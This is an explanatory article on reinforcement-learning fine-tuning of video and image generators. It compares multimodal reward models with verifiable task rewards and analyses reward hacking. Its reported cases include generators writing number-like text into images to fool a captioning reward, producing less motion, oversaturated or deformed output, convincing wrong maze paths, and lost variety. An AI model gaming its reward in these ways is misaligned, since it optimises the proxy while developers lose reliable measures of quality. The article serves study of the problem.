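# Reward hacking in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of video generators: multimodal reward models compared with verifiable task rewards

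## How is a video generator trained by reinforcement learning, and what is reward hacking?

A video generator is a neural network that produces a short clip from a text prompt, a still image or both. Developers first train it on a very large collection of video with text, which teaches it what moving scenes generally look like. After this stage, the generator still does not follow instructions reliably. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, list the usual faults: people and objects that change identity during a long clip, physically unrealistic contact between objects, unstable motion, and clips that only partly follow complex prompts.

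Developers therefore train the generator further, now often by reinforcement learning. The generator makes several clips, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network so that high-scoring clips become more likely. Research on the main family of methods grew rapidly from mid-2025, and Liu, He and Li (2026) already counted more than 200 papers in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*.

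The reward is a number that stands in for something the developer wants, such as realistic motion or a correctly solved puzzle. In reward hacking, training raises the reward without producing the result the developer wants. How easily this happens depends partly on where the reward comes from and partly on how training uses it.

### From noise to a clip

Most current generators, including the open models Wan and HunyuanVideo, work on latents rather than directly on pixels. A latent is a much smaller array of numbers that an encoder produces by compressing video. A large transformer processes the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into frames.

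Many of these systems learn by flow matching. During training, the developer takes the latent of a real clip, x₀, and an equally large array of random noise, x₁, and mixes them in some proportion t:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the clip, x₀, to pure noise, x₁, at a constant velocity of x₁ − x₀. The network predicts this velocity from the mixture, t and the prompt, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction. Many pairs of clip and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the best prediction is the average velocity over all of them.

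To generate a clip, the sampler draws random noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps, often a few dozen, until t reaches 0. This solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), in which the current position completely determines the next one.

That determinism is convenient for generation but a problem for reinforcement learning, which works by trying variations and making the better ones more probable. Drawing new starting noise produces a new clip, but the draw does not depend on the network's weights, so training cannot make a good draw more likely, and nothing varies after the draw. The update also requires the probability of each step under the network, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* that a deterministic solver provides no usable probability of this kind.

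### Giving each step a probability

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems for image generators by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds a little randomness at every step. The new sampler moves from the current latent xₜ to

xₜ + [v + σ²/(2t) · (xₜ + (1 − t)v)]·Δt + σ√|Δt| · ε

Here v is the predicted velocity, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ sets how much of it the sampler adds. The step Δt is negative because t runs from 1 down to 0. The expression xₜ + (1 − t)v is the network's current estimate of the original noise x₁, so each step removes somewhat more noise than the ODE would and then adds new noise. The correction balances the two so that, with small enough steps, the latents at each value of t have the same overall distribution as under the ODE. In theory, the generator therefore produces the same range of clips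 as before, though by a less direct path.

Every step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution. The network determines its mean, and σ and the step size determine its spread, so the Gaussian density formula gives the probability density of any step the sampler takes. Denoising becomes a sequence of decisions in which the model chooses the next latent based on the current noisy latent and the prompt, and receives a single reward after the last step.

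To see how training uses this, suppose that for one number in the latent, the network put the mean of the next step at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampler landed on 0.60. If an adjusted network puts the mean at 0.52, the step taken becomes about 1.2 times as probable as it was. Reinforcement learning pushes this probability ratio up for good clips and down for bad ones. A real latent contains many numbers, and Zhu and colleagues average the logarithm of the ratio over all of them, which keeps it within a manageable range.

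### One training update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and used it to train a language model on mathematics problems. PPO, the standard method before it, trains a second large network to predict the reward, then judges each result against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares several attempts at the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example clips of correct solutions. According to Zhu and colleagues, SFT teaches the model what a valid solution looks like but does not directly optimise whether the model's own clips are correct. Reinforcement learning is then used for that. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model.

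Each update begins with a group of rollouts, which are complete samples that the model generates during training and that each receive a reward. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 in the image experiments of Flow-GRPO. Video takes far more compute per sample. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a video generator on mazes and robot navigation, used groups of eight and cut the sampler from 50 steps to 30 during training. The clips in a group can differ in both their starting noise and the noise added during sampling, although *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives all clips for one prompt the same starting noise.

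The next step is to score the clips and convert each score into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four clips have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Clip | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
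|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

Training will make clip D more likely and the other three less likely, with the largest decrease for A. The exact values depend on the formula used for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The sample formula divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.346 and an advantage of 1.44 for D.

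The formula discards the absolute level of the scores. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10 would produce the same four advantages, though even the best of those clips may be poor by any outside standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias in GRPO, which enlarges the advantages in groups whose scores barely differ because it divides by the standard deviation. If four clips are nearly equal in everything the developer cares about, a quirk of the scoring procedure that adds a few hundredths of a point can influence the update as strongly as a real success would.

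Training then adjusts the network's weights to increase an objective. Each denoising step of each clip contributes its probability ratio times the clip's advantage. All steps of a clip have the same advantage because the reward came only at the end. GRPO limits the ratio to prevent large jumps. Liu and colleagues set the limit for Wan-R1 at 0.2, so the useful range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. In the one-number example, moving the mean to 0.53 would raise the ratio to about 1.29. Clip D's ratio would be capped at 1.2, so its contribution would be 2.0 instead of 2.15, and raising the ratio further would gain nothing. Clip A has a negative advantage, so lowering its ratio improves the objective, but only down to 0.8. If A has become more likely by mistake, the limit does not reduce the penalty.

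Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still move the model a long way. The objective therefore usually subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. This distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For Gaussian steps with the same variance, it equals the squared distance between the two models' means divided by twice the variance. With a variance of 0.01 and a reference mean of 0.50, moving the trained model's mean from 0.52 to 0.70 makes it ten times as far from the reference and raises the divergence a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.0.

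*DeepSeekMath* put the KL penalty in the objective rather than the reward, so the penalty does not affect the advantages. The Wan-R1 training used a penalty weight β of 0.04. Xue and colleagues omit the penalty by default because they saw little difference without it, though some other video experiments found otherwise.

After the update, the new model produces a new group of clips for the next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

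### Where the reward comes from

The update uses one number per clip, the reward, and works the same way however that number is obtained. Developers produce it in two main ways.

A multimodal reward model is a trained neural network that takes images or video, usually with the prompt, and returns a score. Some are trained on human choices between outputs. Others are general vision-language models, which accept images and text, and which the developer prompts to judge the output. For one comparison, Liu and colleagues prompted such a model, Qwen2.5-VL, to assess whether a generated clip solved its maze correctly. The advantage of multimodal reward models is that the same model can score videos of a maze, a dance or a pouring liquid without a stated rule for what counts as good.

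A verifiable reward comes from applying a stated rule to task data or to a known right answer. In the maze example, a tracking program finds the moving ball in the first frame of the clip and records the position of its centre in each later frame. A rule then compares this path with the correct one. In the strictest version, the reward is 1 if every step matches and 0 otherwise. The correct path has to be known beforehand, so this kind of work tends to use puzzles that a program can generate and solve. Zhu and colleagues build theirs with rule-based planners and keep each puzzle's layout and goal for the later check.

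Measured proxies fall between these two kinds of reward. A fixed formula computes them from the output of a frozen network. The robot-navigation reward in *Wan-R1* is one example, and it uses a video from a real robot as the right answer. A frozen image network, DINOv2 or CLIP, turns each frame of the generated clip and the real video into a list of numbers. The formula then combines how similar the frames are, whether the two videos change at the same pace, and how well their first and last frames agree. No network rates the clip as a whole. But the score only measures resemblance as represented by the image network, so a high score does not prove that the route leads to the target.

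Researchers use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Liu and colleagues call their navigation reward verifiable. The Flow-GRPO experiments also treat scores on GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the requested objects, as verifiable, although those scores depend on an object detector that can be wrong. The maze check also has a learned part if the tracker is a neural network, but the network only has to locate a ball, and the rule decides whether the maze is solved.

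### When the reward and the quality part

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Liu and colleagues use the term this way for Flow-GRPO and count a loss of diversity as well as a loss of image quality, so a generator that produces nearly the same attractive picture for every prompt is also reward hacking. The generator does not need to intend this, because the update reinforces any output that scores above the group average, regardless of why it scored well.

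Some hacked outputs are degenerate solutions, meaning trivial or absurd outputs that score well. For example, a clip in which almost nothing moves may earn a high smoothness reward, and a maze with every corridor painted will contain the correct path. Other hacked outputs look plausible. In the maze experiments with Qwen2.5-VL as judge, the generator came to produce clips in which the ball moves smoothly along a wrong path.

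"Quality" in the definition can include several outcomes that change separately. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a learned visual reward to train a robot's control policy, a different kind of model from a video generator, to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points, which the overall success rate alone would not have shown. When the reward was the simulator's own record of task completion, training raised success at least as much, with no clear rise in wrong drawers.

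In an ordinary training failure, unlike in reward hacking, the reward does not rise. If the sampler adds too much noise, the samples degrade and the reward can drop to zero, as Liu and colleagues found. The other common cause is a starting model that never succeeds. Liu, Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the Wan generator without SFT first and got poor results, since the untuned model almost never traced a correct path. When all eight clips in a group score zero, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the update has nothing to reinforce. A developer can see such a failure on the reward curve, but in a hacked run the curve rises, so finding the fault requires some other measure of the clips.

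## What do multimodal reward models measure, and how do generators exploit them?

Developers use multimodal reward models for prompts that no stated rule covers, such as a horse galloping across a field, and the approach often works. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used a vision-language model to score an image generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the generator had never drawn successfully. The images matched the prompts much more closely as training progressed, and the improvement extended to activities outside the training prompts, such as taking an exam.

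Each reward model measures only some of what a viewer would notice, so training can make the rest worse without lowering the reward.

### Similarity to the prompt

The simplest scores measure how well an image matches its prompt. Many of them rely on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Its training on captioned images brings the vector for a picture close to the vector for its own caption. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector u and the text vector v:

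similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

CLIP takes in one image at a time, so scoring a video requires scoring frames separately and combining the results, for example by averaging. An average does not depend on frame order, so a video of a glass falling and breaking would get the same score if it ran backwards. A single picture that matches the prompt well, held for five seconds, would score as high as the picture itself. If some frames match the prompt less well than others, replacing them with near copies of the best one raises the reward.

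Black and colleagues found an unusually clear case of reward hacking using a less direct measure of similarity. They gave the finished image to LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and asked "what is happening in this image?". BERTScore, a text-comparison method, then measured how much of the prompt's meaning LLaVA's description covered. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

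This is a typographic attack, in which writing inside an image changes how a model describes it. The reward depended only on the description, so an image containing a rough imitation of the word "six" could get the same reward as an image of six turtles. The evidence is a set of sample images, with no count of how often this happened. The generator was Stable Diffusion v1.4, which makes single images, not video.

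Nearly all the images in the experiment on animals and activities also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's pretraining data may show animals doing everyday human activities mostly as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. The style would be a way of exploiting the scorer only if the second explanation is correct, and the experiment does not establish whether it is.

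### Preference models and the Bradley–Terry loss

A preference model learns from people's choices. Annotators watch two clips made for the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts a network until its scores predict these choices. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the network gives clips A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

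P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

For a pair in which people preferred clip w to clip l, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

If the preferred clip scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding the same amount to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

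*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces VideoReward, a preference model built as part of the VideoAlign project. The researchers used 12 text-to-video systems to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts and arranged these into 182,000 pairs. Professional annotators compared each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and could call a tie. The same annotators also scored every clip from 1 to 5, which allowed a direct comparison of the two kinds of label. A model trained on the pairwise choices consistently predicted people's preferences better than one trained on the scores, which can be the same for two clips even when people can tell which is better.

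The basic formula has no outcome for a tie. Liu and colleagues therefore used an extended version with a parameter θ, which they set to 5. In its standard form, it is

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ·e^(r_B))

The probability for B has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. When the scores are equal, a tie has a probability of two thirds. With a lead of 1, A has a 35% chance of winning, compared with 73% under the basic formula, and it needs a lead of about 3 to reach 80%. The model trained this way gave tied clips nearly equal scores, whereas the basic version often gave them clearly different ones. This matters for GRPO, which can scale up such meaningless differences into full-sized advantages.

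VideoReward builds on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. It takes the prompt and two frames per second of video, at about 448 × 448 pixels, and returns scores for visual quality, motion and text alignment. The visual and motion scores come from special tokens placed after the video and before the prompt. These scores cannot depend on the prompt because each token can use only the information before it. The text-alignment token comes after the prompt, so it can use both the video and the prompt. In designs that read every score from one final token, the same clip could get different visual-quality scores under different prompts.

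Sampling at two frames per second reduces a five-second clip to about ten frames. A flicker, or a hand that has six fingers for a quarter of a second, can fall between two of them. Liu and colleagues found that more frames and higher resolution generally improved the reward model, so some of the lost detail evidently mattered to the annotators.

On a benchmark of 26,500 video pairs from recent generators, VideoReward agreed with people's overall preference in 73.6% of the pairs that had a winner, compared with about 50% for guessing. VideoScore, an older reward model, reached 71.7% on two-second clips from early generators but only 50.2% on the newer benchmark. Improvements in generators alone can therefore make a reward model little better than guessing.

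The three separate scores also make one kind of hacking visible. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses labelled pairs of clips to make the preferred clip more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model. DPO does not score new rollouts during training. They labelled the pairs using the average of VideoReward's three scores. One version of the training used a weaker penalty at high noise levels for moving away from the reference model, and another kept the penalty constant. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which VideoReward scored the tuned generator's clip above the original's.

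| Penalty | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker at high noise | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 |
| Constant | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 |

With the weaker penalty, the clips usually gained on visual and motion quality but matched the prompt less well. A single combined score could have hidden this loss. The constant penalty improved all three measures, and human reviewers confirmed the improvement. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues steered generation with a latent reward model, which scores the generator's internal representation before decoding. When they gave text alignment no weight, the steered clip beat the original on alignment for only 27% of prompts.

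Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward itself remains open to hacking, even with ties in its training data.

### Clips that move less

The qualities people want in a video can conflict, and Li and colleagues count the trade-off between stable and expressive video among the main difficulties of this kind of training. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a strong negative correlation between reward models' scores for motion and visual quality, so clips with little motion tend to score higher on visual quality. This is probably because movement brings blur, bent limbs and changing faces. If the reward combines these qualities, the generator can raise it by producing less motion.

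To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open generator, VideoCrafter2, in several ways and tested the resulting models on VBench, a standard set of tests for video generators. VBench's dynamic degree score is the share of clips with substantial motion. VideoDPO, an earlier method, applies DPO to video pairs ranked by a combined automatic score.

| Training | Dynamic degree | Motion smoothness | Subject consistency | VBench total |
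|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| SFT on preferred clips | 40.1 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 78.5 |
| VideoDPO | 32.6 | 92.2 | 95.7 | 81.9 |
| McSc | 43.3 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 84.0 |

VideoDPO raised the total score by 1.5 points, but dynamic degree fell by almost ten points, nearly a quarter of its original value. Judged by the total alone, the run would have counted as an improvement. Smoothness also fell by more than five points, so the clips with less motion were not simply cleaner versions of the same scenes.

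McSc trains its own preference model and then changes how much each clip counts in DPO. The weight of the preferred clip is

weight = 0.5 + σ(m_w − m_l)

where m_w and m_l are the motion scores of the preferred and rejected clips, each adding up object and camera motion. If the two clips move equally, the weight is 1. If the preferred clip moves much less, its weight falls towards 0.5, and if it moves much more, the weight rises towards 1.5. The rejected clip gets 2 minus this weight.

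With this correction, dynamic degree ended slightly above its original level. Correcting only for object motion gave 40.6 and correcting only for camera motion gave 38.7, so combining them helped. It is less clear how much of the recovery came from the weights, because McSc also labelled its pairs with a different reward model and the comparison doesn't include unweighted DPO on the new labels. The formula is also puzzling because it raises the rejected clip's weight when that clip moved more, which should push the generator harder away from it.

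These experiments used DPO, but the bias is in the scores, so a generator trained with GRPO can exploit it too. To restore motion, some developers add a reward based on optical flow, the estimated movement of pixels between frames.

### Saturated, simplified and deformed images

Different rewards can damage the same generator in different ways. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps under each of four rewards. The first was HPS, a preference model fine-tuned from CLIP on human choices between images. The second rewarded images in which the object detector Grounding DINO found the requested objects. The third was ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to assess whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with the detector. During each run, they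 also tracked scores from reward models that the training did not use.

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and saturated colours. The HPS score and a separate aesthetic score rose, while scores for showing the right objects fell, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the named objects. Those runs improved on the scores they were trained on, but their scores for human preference and image quality fell. Combining HPS with the detector made the gains steadier and more moderate, but the images remained oversaturated.

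Deformities appeared under all four rewards. The images contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and human bodies that merged with the heads of bears. To test whether reward models penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one clean and one visibly deformed image for the same prompt. They recorded which image each model scored higher and counted a tie as half a correct answer.

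| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score, a small network that rates an image's appeal from its CLIP features, scored the deformed image higher more than half the time. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score. A detector can find a tennis racket even if it is bent, so its reward gives the generator almost no training signal for drawing the object properly. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to give overall scores, and the preference model ImageReward did better, but neither was reliable.

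Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It uses a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and asks it whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

reward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure uses about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question. It finds images that the model misjudges with the current wording, uses those errors to write revised versions, and keeps the versions that best separate clean images from faulty ones. The model's weights do not change. If any images in the 202 test pairs were also used for this tuning, the accuracy of 0.80 would overstate how well the method works on new images. ArtifactReward still scored the deformed image higher in almost one pair out of five.

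GPT-4o rated realism higher in every setting when ArtifactReward was added to training. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, training with HPS lowered the realism rating, and adding ArtifactReward raised it again.

| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

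HPS made the images more attractive but less realistic. ArtifactReward reversed the loss of realism but reduced the aesthetic gain, and the images still matched their prompts slightly less well than before training. But in the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, HPS alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, so a reward that harms a good generator may still improve a weak one. GPT-4o's ratings are weaker evidence than human ratings would be, because GPT-4o is itself a judge model.

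All of this concerns single images. Developers could apply ArtifactReward to each frame of a clip separately, but that would miss a cup that looks normal in every frame and changes shape between them.

### Loss of variety

These reward models usually score one output at a time, so they don't measure variety across outputs. Suppose one composition for a prompt scores 0.9 and ten others score 0.8. Training will keep making the first more likely at the expense of the others. The average reward rises and no individual image gets worse, but the generator may eventually produce almost nothing except the first composition.

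Training on the LAION aesthetic predictor can change a generator's whole style. The predictor learned from 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. When Black and colleagues used it as the reward, a generator that had made natural-looking pictures of animals began producing artistic drawings. Hong and colleagues saw less diverse images after training on the detector or ORM. They also mention DRaFT, an earlier method for tuning image generators, whose developers reported that some tuned models lost diversity and produced visual patterns specific to the reward.

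These reports are based largely on looking at samples and do not show how much variety is lost. The problem is common enough that Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO for generators has a separate category for methods that preserve diversity, and *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) focuses on it. One possible remedy is to score the whole set of outputs together. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier project on image generators that computed a reward from the distribution of outputs.

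### How reliable are judge models?

A judge model receives the prompt, a written instruction and frames from the clip. Depending on the instruction, it returns a score, a choice between two clips or the probability of a particular answer. It needs no preference data, and a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the instruction, which makes it the most flexible kind of reward model. ArtifactReward works this way, as did the judge that scored mazes in Wan-R1. The developer's settings and the model's input limit determine how many frames it receives, and it misses anything that happens between those frames. Coarse scores are also a problem for GRPO, because a group in which every clip gets 4 out of 5 provides no training signal.

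Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, found that some judges give almost exactly this kind of mark. Five video-language models answered questions from a collection of 2,400 questions about 217 real videos. Five judge models that had access to the videos marked the answers from 1 to 5. For comparison, a group of language models, given the correct answers but not the videos, marked the same answers after several rounds of debate.

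Video-LLaVA, one of the judges, gave every system scores close to 4 in nearly every question category. The debate's scores were much lower, with averages below 2 for one system. Liu and Zhang measured each judge's agreement with the debate using weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Video-LLaVA's kappa ranged from about −0.02 to 0.03 across the categories. GPT-4o's was much higher, above 0.5 in several categories, with a maximum of 0.60.

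Combining several judges did not improve the results. When GPT-4o received the reviews of four other models before giving its final score, its agreement with the debate generally fell, with category averages from 0.03 to 0.43. Liu and Zhang then kept only the best-performing judges in each category, but this did not beat GPT-4o alone either. Fine-tuning Video-LLaVA to understand video better improved its agreement only slightly, and its scores stayed too high.

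GPT-4o's lead should be treated with some caution because the model also took part, in a text-only role, in the debate that set the standard. Some of its agreement with that standard could come from shared marking habits. Human marks would have been a more independent standard.

Grading a written answer about a video also differs from judging a generated clip. Yang and colleagues tested models as judges of generated clips. The table gives the percentage of pairs on two benchmarks, excluding ties, in which each model agreed with people's choices.

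| Model | MonetBench | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| Gemini | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| VisionReward | 72.1 | 74.4 |
| McSc's reward model | 81.5 | 82.7 |

GPT-4o, the best judge in the test by Liu and Zhang, did no better than chance on MonetBench. VisionReward and the McSc model, which were trained on human judgements of video, did much better. The McSc model also writes out its reasoning on each quality before it compares the clips. A version trained without this reasoning scored 77.5 and 77.7, so most of the McSc model's lead over the general models came from something else, probably the preference data. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison to demonstrate their own model, and a different instruction might have improved the results of GPT-4o and Gemini.

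GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are considerably more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well a judge built on a current model would perform. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests 17 video-language judges from eight model families, three of them fine-tuned for judging or as reward models. For each of 630 pairs of answers to questions about very long video collections, the judge receives 128 frames and chooses the better answer. Spread evenly over 100 hours, 128 frames are about 47 minutes apart, so the judge's accuracy depends heavily on which frames it gets. The test therefore compares even spacing with a search for the passages most relevant to the question. A generated clip lasting a few seconds doesn't require such a search. Its judge needs to notice small faults and unnatural motion, and accuracy on written answers about long videos is weak evidence of that ability.

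## Why does optimisation find a reward model's errors?

A reward model's score for a clip is the clip's true quality plus an error:

reward = quality + error

A reward model's score for a clip is the clip's true quality plus an error, which is positive if the model overrates the clip and negative if it underrates it. Training uses only this sum. If eight clips for one prompt are equally good, the highest-scoring clip has the largest error, and GRPO will make clips like it more likely. If the clips also differ in quality, the highest-scoring one will usually be both better than average and overrated, since both raise the score. An error shared by every clip in the group does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

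Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real. It assumes that quality and error vary independently and that both follow normal distributions. If a clip's lead is the amount by which it exceeds the average, then

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the error one of 0.05, the fraction is 0.8, so a clip that scores 0.20 above average is on average 0.16 better and 0.04 overrated. If the clips later become more alike, and the standard deviation of their quality falls to 0.025, the fraction drops to 0.2. Error then makes up four fifths of any lead, and training mostly reinforces whatever the reward model overrates.

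Under these assumptions, however, a higher score still means higher expected quality. Independent noise wastes some of the training but cannot make the clips worse. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the reward model overrates particular kinds of output.

### How training changes the share of each outcome

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Let p₀(x) be the probability of output x under the reference model and p(x) its probability after training. At the best possible p, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective. This requires the quantity

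reward(x) − β · log(p(x) / p₀(x))

to be the same for every output. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(reward(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(reward(x)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The smaller β is, the weaker the penalty and the stronger the effect of the reward. With β at 0.01, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two outputs by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A composition that scores 0.9 can therefore crowd out ten others that score 0.8.

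The same formula applies to whole outcomes, such as "correct" or "wrong". Taking its logarithm and differentiating with respect to 1/β gives the proportional rate at which an outcome's share grows as the penalty weakens:

growth rate = mean reward of the outcome − current mean reward of all outputs

At the start of training, the current mean reward is the reference model's. An outcome therefore becomes more likely at first if its mean reward exceeds the average for its alternatives, a rule that Luo and colleagues tested in robot experiments. The alternatives are usually everything else the model produces. But if a maze generator always draws a complete path and varies only its choice at one junction, the only alternative to a wrong turn is the right one, so wrong turns become more likely at first if their mean reward exceeds that of right turns.

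A generator might produce rollouts that are 20% correct, 15% wrong but convincing, and 65% poor. Suppose the reward model scores these groups 0.80, 0.85 and 0.20, which puts the convincing mistakes slightly above the correct rollouts. The average score is about 0.42. Correct and convincing rollouts both score far above it, so training initially makes both more common and poor ones less common.

| β | Correct (%) | Wrong but convincing (%) | Poor (%) | Mean reward |
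|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 | 15.0 | 65.0 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 47.1 | 45.3 | 7.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.85 |

The share of correct clips rises from 20% to about 36% and then 47%, falls back to 33%, and ends at about 1%. It peaks at just under 48% when β is about 0.16 and the mean reward reaches 0.80. Beyond that point, correct clips score below the average, and convincing mistakes begin to replace them. The mean reward rises throughout, but by only a few hundredths during the last large drops in the correct share.

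Optimisation can make convincing mistakes more common even when the reward model ranks correct clips above them. If the two scores are swapped, so that correct clips get 0.85 and convincing mistakes 0.80, the share of convincing mistakes still rises from 15% to 34% at a β of 0.2, because they replace poor clips. It falls again only under stronger optimisation, to 22% at a β of 0.05.

A better starting model has less room to improve before the misranking takes effect. Suppose that after SFT, 60% of clips are correct, 35% are convincing mistakes and 5% are poor, with the same scores as before. The average score is 0.79, barely below that of a correct clip, so the correct share can rise only to about 60.3% before it falls.

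The formula describes the optimum of the penalised objective, which a real run may never reach. A run with no penalty has no such optimum, and further training has much the same effect as lowering β. The formula also assumes that training only reweights outputs the reference model can already produce, whereas fine-tuning a whole network can create new behaviour, as Luo and colleagues point out. The values of β in the table are not comparable with the 0.04 used for Wan-R1, because GRPO rescales the rewards before subtracting the penalty.

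### Measuring over-optimisation

Goodhart's law, which predates reward models, says that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Developers had often seen this effect in language models, but human ratings were too expensive for careful measurement. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

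The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where the starting model scores 0, and a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at exp(a/b). A run that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point, or 7.4 times as far in KL divergence, therefore loses everything it gained.

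Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here the gold score followed d · (a − b · d). They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Choosing the highest score from enough candidates therefore produces over-optimisation even when the network learns nothing new.

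Larger proxies and more comparison data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less: a model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

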